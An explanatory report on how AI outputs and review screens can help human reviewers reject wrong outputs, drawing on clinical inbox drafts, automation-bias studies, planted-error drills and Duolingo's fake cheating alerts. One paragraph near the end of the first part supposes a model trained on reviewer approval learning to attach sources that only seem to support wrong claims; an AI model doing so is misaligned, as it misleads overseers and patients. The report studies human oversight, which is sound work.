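# Designing AI outputs that human reviewers can reject cheaply and credibly

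## What makes a rejection cheap and what makes it credible

Hospitals, software companies and government offices now use AI systems to produce drafts, diagnoses, warnings, code and proposed actions, and have a human reviewer accept, change or reject each output before it takes effect. This protects people only if the reviewer stops the wrong outputs, and reviewers often let them through. Some remedies change the reviewer's training, pay or authority. Designers can also change the output by including the model's confidence level, showing alternatives, making claims easy to check or splitting the output into small pieces. They can change the screen around it to make accepting harder or overriding easier. The design question is which of these changes help a reviewer reject an output when it is wrong.

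### A doctor and a drafted reply

In 2023, UC San Diego Health worked with the records company Epic to introduce a system that uses a language model to draft replies to messages patients send their doctors through the hospital's website. A draft is usually ready when the doctor opens the message, and the doctor can choose "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) shows some of the drafts beside the replies that doctors sent. In one example, a patient's knee had got better but an elbow hurt. The 103-word draft suggested that an x-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The doctor kept only the sentence about the knee. In the 59-word reply, the doctor explained that without a fall or an impact an x-ray was unlikely to show much, and that an examination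 should come first.

To accept the draft, the doctor would only have had to read it and click, though bad advice could have had consequences later. To reject it, the doctor had to read it, find what was wrong by thinking it through or checking the chart, and write a replacement. Two other burdens rarely arise in an inbox, where nobody sees the discarded draft, but would arise if software flagged a possible tumour on a scan and the flag stayed in the patient's record. A doctor who dismissed the flag would have to explain why, and would bear the blame alone if the dismissal was wrong. A doctor who wrongly followed the flag could at least point to the software.

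Even in the inbox, reading drafts takes time. Across 10,679 replies, Tai-Seale's group estimated that drafts increased the time doctors spent reading before they began a reply by 21.8%, while the time they spent writing did not change significantly. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford, who on average used the draft in 20% of the replies for which they had one. They saved no time either, although those who answered surveys before and after reported a lighter load. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports a similar rate of use, 19.4%, at a New York health system, where the software also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to review.

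*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an AI-drafted reply can fail: the clinician has to rewrite so much that the draft saves no work, or a poor draft goes out unedited. To estimate how much rewriting drafts would need, the study compared them with replies that paid expert clinicians had written to the same messages. For small models without special adaptation, only about 7% of the draft's content matched the expert's reply, and the draft covered about 26% of what the expert wrote. These figures probably overstate the editing needed, since a doctor may be happy to send a draft that differs from what they would have written. Still, they show that accepting and rejecting a draft are far from the only options, since a clinician can also edit it.

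### Cheap and credible are different things

A rejection is cheap when it takes the reviewer little more time or effort than acceptance would and does little more harm to their standing. It is credible when other people have reason to believe it. For that, the reviewer must reject wrong outputs much more often than right ones and give a reason that others can check. The doctor's remark about the elbow is such a reason, because a colleague could ask the patient about a fall.

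A rejection can be easy to make without being credible. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* reports that 7% of the AI drafts in its study were unsafe to send unedited. Suppose a doctor working with such drafts rejects every one on sight. Each decision takes almost no effort, but a rejected draft is still only 7% likely to be unsafe, so the rejection provides no new information. Now suppose a second doctor rejects 60% of the unsafe drafts and 5% of the safe ones. This doctor rejects about nine of every hundred drafts, and roughly four of those nine are unsafe. A rejection therefore raises the probability that a draft is unsafe from 7% to 47%, and the hospital would have good reason to review the rejected drafts. But if each rejection requires twenty minutes with the chart, the doctor will soon stop making them, even though they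 are credible.

Real inboxes look more like the first doctor's. Clinicians at Stanford left about four in five drafts unused. If those drafts were unsafe at the same 7% rate, fewer than one in ten discarded drafts was unsafe, even if clinicians discarded every unsafe one. The others went unused because they were too long, had the wrong tone, or the clinician preferred to type. Clinicians could reject a draft easily, but a rejection was almost worthless as a sign that the draft was unsafe.

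### When checking pays

Whether a reviewer should check at all depends on four quantities. Let q be the chance that the output contains an error, s the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, L the loss if the error escapes, and c the cost of checking. A reviewer who accepts without looking expects to lose q × L. One who checks pays c for certain and still loses q × (1 − s) × L to the errors that the check misses. The second sum is smaller when

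q × s × L > c

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves an equivalent condition for software that reads figures off financial documents, and concludes from it that no single confidence threshold suits fields whose errors cost different amounts.

To illustrate the doctor's case with invented numbers, suppose one draft in twenty contains an error that matters (q = 5%), and checking the chart catches it six times in ten (s = 60%). A missed error wastes two hours on phone calls and a needless visit (L = 120 minutes), and the check takes three minutes (c = 3). Checking then saves q × s × L = 3.6 minutes per draft on average, which is 36 seconds more than it takes. If the records system is slow and the check takes four minutes, checking takes more time than it saves.

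The rule as it stands assumes that once the doctor has found an error, rejecting the draft takes no longer than accepting it. If rejecting takes k minutes longer, each error caught saves only L − k minutes, and the condition becomes q × s × (L − k) > c. With k at 20 minutes, the doctor's expected saving falls from 3.6 minutes to 3.0, which leaves no net gain from checking. If rejecting takes too much extra time, the doctor therefore has no reason to look for errors in the first place.

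Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, adds repair time to a similar model and lets the worker choose how long to check, with each further minute less likely to turn up an error. A worker who knows the AI's error rate stops when another minute is no longer worth it, and the rate of undetected errors settles at the average time needed to find an existing error, divided by L − k. With 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 lost if it escapes, that rate is about 0.85% for any AI that errs more often than that. A more accurate model therefore speeds up the work without reducing the rate of undetected errors, whereas making errors quicker to find does reduce it. This is about the best theoretical case for working on the form of outputs as well as their accuracy, though Lijo reports that the exact result drifts if the search is assumed to have a different shape.

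How carefully a reviewer checks depends on the error rate, q, that the reviewer believes. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers that checked short financial briefs, some of which contained deliberate errors. The instructions counted a full check as 27 minutes and a missed error as 600, so a full check was worth doing only if the error rate was above 4.5%. When the true rate was 30% and the reviewer knew it, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told the reviewer the rate was 3%, a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of briefs. Every review that looked up a line exposing the error corrected it, and all the missed errors came from reviews that never looked. The reviewers were copies of one language model with the time values written into their instructions, so the experiment shows that this calculation can determine how much a reviewer checks, but leaves open whether people make the same calculation.

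Each property of an output is meant to move a particular term. The following table continues the doctor's example, again with invented numbers.

| Property of the output | Term | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty | q | The system flags a fifth of drafts; 20% of those are wrong and 1% of the others. A check is worth 14.4 minutes on a flagged draft and 0.7 on the rest. |
| Visible alternatives | s | Comparing two drafts raises the chance of spotting an error from 60% to 80%. A check is worth 4.8 minutes. |
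| Claims that can be checked | c | The chart entry appears beside each claim, and the check takes one minute where it took three. |
| Small, separable pieces | k | The doctor strikes out one sentence and keeps the others. Rejecting costs 2 minutes where it cost 20. |
| Effort of accepting and overriding | c, k | The doctor must open the chart before sending anything, so skipping the check no longer saves three minutes. Or one click replaces the form for an override. |

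No row changes the loss L. The patient and the hospital bear most of it, while the doctor bears c personally and immediately. If the doctor feels only a tenth of L, checking is worth 0.36 minutes of their time, so even the one-minute check isn't worth making for them.

### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting or ignoring one that is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these behaviors from trust, which is a state of mind. A reviewer may distrust a system and follow it anyway to save time. In earlier research on automation in general, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called the two failures misuse and disuse. Underreliance is also called algorithm aversion, a name from later work on people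 who ignore good advice because it comes from a machine.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. Much of the early evidence comes from aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simplified simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched gauges and reported positions on a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses, and were told that the aid sometimes erred but the gauges were always right. On six occasions the aid failed to announce a real event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, which Skitka calls omission errors, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students made an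 average of 3.92 commission errors by following it.

The students followed about two in three of the aid's wrong recommendations, even though they had an infallible gauge on the same screen and underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing 82% when it was 94%. Misplaced faith in the aid therefore doesn't explain their errors. Perhaps checking the gauge was harder than it sounds while a joystick needed constant attention, or perhaps students who took part for course credit didn't much mind being wrong. The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 events against 83.68 for the group without it. Automation bias persists partly because an aid that occasionally misleads people helps them the rest of the time.

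Researchers then studied automation bias outside the cockpit. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which covered studies from aviation, medicine and the military and traced the failures to how people divide their attention. It also describes a 2012 review that documented the bias among clinicians using decision support. A cockpit aid's recommendation was either right or wrong, but a reply drafted by a language model can be right about the knee and wrong about the elbow. Ibrahim's group adds that fluent, confident prose hides errors, and that models tend to agree with what the user already believes.

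Overreliance is not always a mistake. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, summarises an argument from Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure of the answer, they should follow the AI, even though the usual definition will count this as overreliance on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. The decision rule leads to the same conclusion. When q × s × L is below c, the right policy is to accept the output without checking it, even though some errors will get through.

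### Discrimination and suspicion

If a hospital's doctors start rejecting more AI drafts, they may have become better at telling wrong drafts from right ones (discrimination) or more willing to reject any draft (suspicion). The rejection rate alone doesn't show which. More suspicion catches more errors but also discards more good drafts. Only better discrimination catches more errors without this loss, and only it makes a rejection more credible. The distinction comes from signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out a faint signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying the theory to people who watch for AI errors. Researchers can measure both discrimination and suspicion by planting errors in drafts.

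The design of an AI aid can change how much evidence people require before making a judgement without detectably changing how well they judge, and accuracy figures may not show the shift. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of sixteen words, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present than people without AI. Those given tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation kept roughly the same standard as people without AI, but took 48.5 seconds per judgement, compared with 28.9 seconds for people given only a recommendation. Neither accuracy nor discrimination, the ability to tell whether a theme was present or absent, differed significantly between the groups. The study measured people's standard for saying a theme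 was present, which is not quite the same as their readiness to reject an AI output.

### Where the rival views part

Advocates of stating uncertainty think reviewers would check well if they knew where to look. Advocates of showing alternatives think reviewers who see only one answer fail to consider others, and that showing a second answer fixes this. Those who favour checkable claims want evidence beside each statement so that reviewers can check it instead of guessing. Those who favour splitting outputs into small pieces argue that people approve large ones because nobody can read them properly. Others blame the ease of accepting, and would add a step before the accept button or remove steps from the override. Sceptics answer that reviewers mostly know how to reject outputs but lack the time, authority or reward for doing so.

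Three questions separate these designs. One is whether a design helps reviewers tell right answers from wrong ones or only makes them more suspicious (or, when it backfires, less). In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) showed 46 physicians a dermatology system's answers together with its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who were initially wrong adopted the system's right answer 76.9% of the time when they thought at least one source supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. But when the system was wrong and the physician was initially right, the share who kept their own answer was 34.8% when a source seemed to support the system, compared with 92% otherwise. Physicians were therefore more likely to accept both right and wrong answers when the sources seemed supportive, as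 they would be if they were less suspicious. Apparent support was still somewhat informative, since the system was right more often when most raters found a source supportive. The wrong-advice figures rest on only 48 decisions, and support was not randomly assigned, so an answer that is persuasive for other reasons may also make its sources look better.

Sources differ on whether the obstacle is the cost of checking or the motive to check. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that in regulated firms the cost of checking limits the use of AI more than the frequency of error does. A tool for reading fields off forms is therefore worthwhile even if people review everything, while one for matters of judgement may not be. EDPS (2025), a report from the European Union's data protection supervisor, warns that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes, and lists among the assumptions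 to examine that operators have the authority to decide. Evidence from airline pilots complicates both views. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, which suggests that motive matters. Yet accountability imposed by the experimenters made no significant difference, so pilots who feel accountable may just be more careful people. Motive may also affect how well reviewers tell correct outputs from wrong ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists poor motivation, lapses of attention and gaps in training among the things that stop overseers from noticing the cues to an error.

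Finally, a property that is evidence of a sound claim may stop being so once developers train a model to show it. Today a source beside a claim is some evidence that the claim is sound. But if developers reward a model whenever reviewers approve its answers, the model earns as much for a source that only seems to support a claim as for one that does. In the dermatology study, physicians who saw apparent support for a wrong answer gave up a correct one in 15 of 23 cases, and a model trained this way would be rewarded for all 15.

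## How planted errors show whether reviewers can reject

Organisations usually know how often their reviewers approve AI output, because the software logs it, but the approval rate shows very little about whether reviewers reject the bad outputs. Suppose 70 of 1,000 drafted replies to patients are unsafe, which is the 7% rate that Mass General Brigham reported. Doctors who find and reject all 70 approve 93% of the drafts. Doctors who reject 70 drafts at random also approve 93%, but they catch only about five of the unsafe drafts and send about 65 to patients.

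The problem is one of too many unknowns. Let q be the share of outputs that are wrong, H the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject, and F the share of right outputs that they reject. Then

rejection rate = q × H + (1 − q) × F

The log supplies only the left-hand side, but the hospital wants to know H and F, and it generally doesn't know q either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, likewise notes that an override rate near zero may mean that clinicians accept everything, or that the model is accurate, the cases are simple or the workflow leaves no room to disagree. A high rate may only mean that clinicians are tired of alerts.

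Planting errors avoids this problem. If someone deliberately puts a mistake into an output, the organisation knows the output is wrong without relying on the reviewer's opinion, so the share of planted errors that reviewers reject directly estimates H. Outputs that experts have confirmed as right give an estimate of F.

Medical journals planted errors to test their own reviewers long before anyone reviewed AI drafts. In the late 1990s, researchers at the BMJ took a paper that the journal was about to publish, inserted eight errors and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The typical reviewer among the 221 who responded spotted two errors, nobody spotted more than five, and 16% spotted none. The journal later ran a trial of reviewer training, which helped only slightly. These reviewers were experts who had weeks to do the job and no machine suggesting an answer, so a low catch rate among people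 reviewing AI drafts is not in itself evidence that AI has made them careless.

### Reliance drills

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose that organisations routinely plant errors, much as many already send their staff fake phishing emails to see who falls for them. In a reliance drill, the organisation deliberately worsens an AI system's advice to test whether a user will follow it on a problem the user would have solved better alone. A doctor who misses an error that no unaided doctor would have caught is not over-reliant in this sense, so the organisation needs some idea of how well its staff do without the AI.

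The proposal has five steps. Investigators first choose an error, which should be hard enough that some people miss it and serious enough that missing it matters. Where a fast and roughly right answer is good enough, they must decide how large an error is unacceptable, or plant errors of several sizes and see which ones reviewers miss. They can edit the output by hand or instruct the model to mislead. When instructed to mislead, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini gave a narrowed valve as the cause of a heart sound typical of a hole between the heart's upper chambers, with a short and plausible explanation. Without the instruction, it usually answered the question correctly.

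The next step is a risk assessment. An unannounced drill during normal work gives the most realistic result but is also the most likely to hurt someone. Hunter's group would let some doctors suspend drills, and would confine drills in nuclear command to a training environment. After the drill, investigators check whether any faulty advice that a user followed did damage, and whether the drill made staff anxious, led them to distrust good advice or drove them to an AI tool that nobody monitors. The final step is to correct over-reliance, first with a warning and then with a training course. If dangerous errors keep getting through, the organisation might remove the AI.

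Drafted replies to patients are one of the proposal's examples. The system would corrupt perhaps one draft in a thousand, block sending during the drill, and flag any doctor who tried to send the corrupted draft as potentially over-reliant. A doctor who handles 20 drafts a day for 250 days would see about five planted errors a year. A careful doctor who catches 90% of errors would still have a 41% chance of missing at least one of the five, while a careless doctor who catches 60% would have an 8% chance of catching all five. A flag is therefore weak evidence about an individual, and a disciplinary process based on flags would punish many careful doctors. Across 500 doctors, though, the drills would produce 2,500 tests a year, enough to measure fairly precisely how often a hospital's doctors as a whole catch planted errors.

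A more basic weakness is that a doctor who rejects every draft passes every drill. Hunter and colleagues recognise the danger of under-reliance and want debriefings to warn staff against it. They also outline a trial that could detect it, in which about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 hard questions in an hour. One group would work without AI, a second with AI, and a third with AI and one or two drills, followed by feedback. If the third group scored worse overall than the second, the drills would probably have made them too wary of good advice. But the drill proposed for everyday use measures only H, and without F it cannot show whether a reviewer is good at spotting errors or just rejects too readily.

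### Fake cheating alerts

Duolingo has measured something close to both. People take its English test at home, and the result can have serious consequences for them. One of the company's security systems analyses the rhythm of a test taker's keystrokes for signs of copy-typing, or typing out text from another source instead of composing it. The system flags about 1% of people who didn't copy-type. A proctor then watches the recording and accepts or rejects the alert.

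In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) attached fake copy-typing alerts to 170 finished test sessions and mixed these sessions into the proctors' normal work without telling the proctors. None of these sessions had triggered a real alert, and earlier proctors had found no misconduct in them. The test takers already had their certified scores, so a wrong decision could not affect them. Proctors rejected 50% of the fake alerts.

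Duolingo then changed the proctors' instructions. The original guidelines listed irregular typing among the suspicious behaviours that could confirm an alert. This was poor confirmation because the alert itself was based on typing, so a proctor who accepted it on those grounds was arguably counting the same evidence twice. The new guidelines dropped irregular typing, added the presence of an external resource, and told proctors not to uphold an alert if they saw nothing suspicious in the video. About five months after the first experiment, Belzak and colleagues ran a second one with 170 different sessions, and proctors rejected 71% of the fake alerts. Over the same two periods, the share of genuine alerts that proctors rejected in their work rose from 9% to 13%.

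Both rejection rates went up, so the proctors had become more suspicious. Whether they had also become better at telling fake alerts from genuine ones takes a calculation. The usual measure of discrimination is d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means reviewers reject wrong and right outputs equally often. The following table counts all the genuine alerts as correct.

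| | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fake alerts rejected (H) | 50% | 71% |
| Genuine alerts rejected (F) | 9% | 13% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.34 | 1.68 |
| Likelihood ratio of a rejection (H ÷ F) | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Rejections that are correct, if 10% of alerts are wrong | 38% | 38% |
| Accepted alerts that are wrong, if 10% of alerts are wrong | 5.8% | 3.6% |

Proctors did get better at telling fake alerts from genuine ones. If they had only become more suspicious, the rise in rejected genuine alerts from 9% to 13% would have come with a rise in rejected fakes from 50% to about 58%, rather than to 71%. Yet a rejection was no more credible than before. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier a proctor is to reject a fake alert than a genuine one, stayed at about 5.5 because the extra suspicion cancelled the gain from better discrimination. If one alert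 in ten is wrong, 38% of rejections will be justified under either set of guidelines. However, the share of accepted alerts that are wrong falls by more than a third. This matters more to test takers, because an innocent person can lose their result when a proctor accepts an alert.

Nobody verified the genuine alerts in the table, so some of the 9% and 13% that proctors rejected must have been real false alarms, which they were right to reject. Suppose that 10% of genuine alerts were false alarms and that proctors rejected these as often as they rejected the fakes. Then they wrongly rejected only 4.4% of the correct alerts under the old guidelines and 6.6% under the new ones. The likelihood ratio would be about 11 in both periods, and more than half of all rejections would have been justified. Under this particular assumption, rejections still became no more credible, but they could easily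 be twice as credible as the table suggests.

Belzak and colleagues also did not assign the guidelines at random. They ran the two experiments months apart on different sessions, so other changes in the proctors or the test could have contributed to the difference. The detector's scores for the two sets of sessions were very similar, though.

The overall figures also average over large differences between nationalities. Under the original guidelines, proctors rejected 68% of the fake alerts against American, Canadian and French test takers, 40% of those against Indians and only 18% of those against Chinese test takers. Under the revised guidelines, the rates rose to 87%, 58% and 71% respectively. Only the rise for Chinese test takers was statistically significant. Each percentage rests on between 15 and 30 people, so the exact values mean little, but the original gap between Chinese and Western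 test takers is too large to put down to chance. An approval log could not have revealed this gap, because a higher acceptance rate for one nationality might have reflected more cheating. The fake alerts ruled out that explanation because they concerned sessions in which earlier proctors had found nothing wrong.

### Doctors given wrong advice

The experiments on doctors are smaller and took place outside normal work, but the outputs they reviewed are closer to what a language model usually produces. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, who asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One had a mistake in the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible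 blood clot. The fourth was about stomach viruses, although the child had symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors. On average, they missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts, according to the summary in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one doctor dealt with all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

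The share of doctors who sent a faulty draft unedited was lower, between 35% and 45%. So for each error, at least a fifth of the doctors changed something in the draft but left the error in. This is a concern for hospitals that count edits as a sign of careful review, because a doctor can soften the tone of a message and add a greeting without noticing that the child needs to go to hospital.

Biro's group gave every doctor drafts, so the experiment cannot show how many would have missed ketoacidosis without them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from Pakistan by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, comes closer to isolating the effect of bad advice. The researchers recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six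 fictitious patients, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half the physicians received the recommendations as the model had written them, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

Three physicians graded the reasoning without knowing which version each participant had received. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Participants put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed set. These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because half of the recommendations in the flawed set were sound. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the share of right diagnoses on the altered ones fell from about 90% to about 62%. Even that drop understates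 the effect on participants who read the wrong advice, because only about 70% consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any wrong information would have this effect, whether it came from a machine, a textbook or a colleague. An earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, gives their reply some support. Physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy about equally. The trial in Pakistan also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone, which Hunter's definition of over-reliance requires. And since everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the course helped, only that physicians could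 still be misled after taking it.

The objection is less damaging than it sounds for designers of outputs. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system needs to know how often its doctors will repeat the system's mistakes, and it makes little difference to the patient whether the doctors would have repeated a colleague's mistakes just as often. But the objection does mean that a designer cannot learn what to change by comparing right advice with wrong advice.

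An earlier, much-cited experiment has the same limitation. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a rating that the researchers had made up but attributed to a new AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience evidently offers some protection, but the 30% error rate was far higher than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

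Dratsch later suggested that systems could show the probability of each output, according to RSNA, the radiological society whose journal published the study. That may well help, but all the readers in the experiment received the suggestions in the same form, so it didn't test whether another form would have helped.

### Testing the output instead of the person

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether doctors reject bad drafts more reliably when the relevant chart entry appears beside each claim. It prepares two versions of each draft, one plain and one with chart entries, using some drafts that contain errors and some confirmed to be correct. It randomly assigns which version of a draft each doctor sees, and no doctor sees both. Every error therefore appears in both formats, and doctors of all skill levels review both formats. If doctors catch more errors in one format, neither easier errors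 nor better doctors can explain the difference. The Zwaan objection no longer applies, because the wrong information is the same in both versions and only its presentation differs.

The hospital should record four results. The shares of wrong and of right drafts that doctors reject give H and F, and together they determine d′ and the likelihood ratio. Here is how three formats might compare, with invented numbers:

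| | Wrong drafts rejected | Right drafts rejected | d′ | Rejections that are correct, if 10% of drafts are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain draft | 50% | 10% | 1.28 | 36% |
| Format that only raises suspicion | 65% | 18.5% | 1.28 | 28% |
| Format that improves discrimination | 65% | 10% | 1.67 | 42% |

A study that planted errors but didn't measure how often reviewers rejected correct drafts would find the last two formats equally good. A warning in red letters on every draft might produce the results in the middle row.

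The third result is how long a rejection takes compared with an acceptance, including the time to write a replacement. Timing matters because a format may help doctors catch more errors simply by making them spend longer on each draft. If they do spend longer, the hospital should check whether doctors given plain drafts and the same extra time catch as many errors. Extra time may not help at all, as in Benk and Miller's experiment.

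The last result is the quality of the doctor's reason for rejecting a draft. The doctor would mark the faulty passage and say in a sentence what is wrong with it. A colleague who doesn't know which format the doctor saw, or whether the draft contained an error, would then try to confirm the reason from the chart. Without this step, a doctor who rejected the reply about the sick child because it was too long would count as having caught the ketoacidosis. The reasons may also reveal mistakes that the experts overlooked in the supposedly correct drafts.

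A test like this needs more material than most of the experiments so far have had. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of wrong drafts needed in each format. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.65 − 0.50)² ≈ 167

If one draft in ten is wrong, the test requires about 1,670 drafts in each format, or 3,340 in all. Forty doctors could review about 84 drafts each, which would take each of them just under three hours at two minutes a draft. The test would include about 1,500 correct drafts per format, well above the roughly 260 needed to detect a rise from 10% to 18.5% in the share wrongly rejected.

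Making half the drafts wrong would cut the total to 668, but doctors would soon notice, and people search harder when they expect to find something. Hunter and colleagues suggest corrupting one draft in a thousand for everyday drills, but at that rate the same comparison would need 167,000 drafts per format. A dedicated test with a moderate error rate can compare two formats, and occasional drills in normal work can then show whether the better one still helps when errors are rare.

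The formula also assumes, optimistically, that every judgement is independent. If each doctor saw only one format, differences between doctors would add noise. With eight wrong drafts per doctor and a tenth of the variation due to the doctor, the requirement would rise from 167 to about 284. Giving every doctor both formats removes most of this problem. Differences between errors are harder to deal with. Biro's 20 doctors made 80 judgements about faulty drafts, but these covered only four errors, and a fifth might have produced quite different results. The hospital would learn far more from forty errors, each judged about four times in each format, than from four errors each judged forty times.

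Experiments can compare ways of reviewing work. Researchers have done this by planting defects in code, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial with 72 physicians that tests a change to how they receive a model's advice.

### Which errors to plant

The easiest errors to plant are false statements, such as a wrong dose or a wrong date. Omissions are probably more dangerous, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. Only five of the 20 doctors caught the draft that never mentioned ketoacidosis. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI's prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and its test set was deliberately full of AI errors, but a fall of that size suggests that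 some readers treated an unmarked image as cleared.

AI reviewers also find omissions hard. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to language models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that they all missed were deletions. In one paper, for instance, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took, and no system raised the possibility of unreported measures. A test that uses only false statements will therefore overstate how well both the reviewers and the format perform. It may also make the wrong format look best, since a chart entry beside each claim doesn't help reviewers notice a claim that is missing from the draft.

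Litvak also found it hard to make the planted errors the right difficulty. The first set was so obvious that the models caught nearly all of them, and it took several attempts to produce a set that separated good systems from bad ones. Litvak sampled evenly from a list of error types, but nobody knows how common each type is in real papers. If real mistakes are mostly of the kinds that reviewers miss, a catch rate of 71% on planted errors overstates how many real ones they catch.

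The same doubt applies to Duolingo. Belzak and colleagues put their fake alerts on sessions that the detector considered almost certainly innocent. In a real false alarm, something about an innocent person's typing looks like copying, perhaps because they pause a lot and look away from the screen, and a proctor may find that suspicious too. Proctors therefore probably reject real false alarms less often than they rejected the fakes.

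Realism matters most when the format under test carries information about the error. Suppose a hospital tests a display of the model's confidence by changing a correct dose in a draft to a wrong one. The model computed its confidence for the original dose, so the display will show high confidence beside the planted error and look useless. If the hospital lowers the number by hand, the display will look better than it is. Planted errors also make displays of sources look better than they are, because an edited dose will plainly contradict the chart entry beside it, whereas a model that makes its own mistake may also pick out a passage that seems to support it. Instructing a model to mislead, as Hunter's group did with GPT-4o mini, doesn't solve this either, because a model that is lying on request may write differently from one that is mistaken.

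It is better to collect the model's own errors. The hospital runs the system on old cases whose correct answers are now known, has experts pick out the wrong drafts, and puts these into the test with any confidence figures and sources the system gave for them. This takes longer than editing errors into drafts, and it yields few rare and catastrophic mistakes, for which planting is still the only practical method. Where planted errors and the model's own are comparable, the hospital can check whether doctors catch both at similar rates.

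### Deceiving the reviewers

Planted errors work best when reviewers don't know which outputs contain them, which means deceiving people at work. Duolingo's proctors did not know that an experiment was under way, but the BMJ told the reviewers in its training trial that the papers were part of a study. Reviewers who know this may read more carefully and catch more errors than they would in normal work. A comparison between two formats is less affected because the extra care applies to both, but that care could still hide the benefit of a format that mainly helps inattentive reviewers.

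A reasonable compromise is to tell staff that some outputs will contain planted errors, without saying which or when, and to explain each one soon afterwards. Phishing tests work in roughly this way. Staff then consent to being tested in general, and the organisation avoids the resentment people feel when they discover a secret experiment. However, a doctor who sees an alarming draft might assume it is a test and put off dealing with it, so the drill system must reveal a planted error as soon as the doctor rejects the draft or tries to send it.

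The people the outputs are about deserve at least as much protection as the reviewers. Duolingo protected its test takers by using only finished sessions with certified scores. A hospital could do the same with old messages that doctors have already answered, in a copy of the records system that cannot send anything. If it plants errors in live work, it has to block the faulty message, remove it from the patient's record, and make sure the real reply isn't late. Emergency departments have no spare capacity for this and should use simulations.

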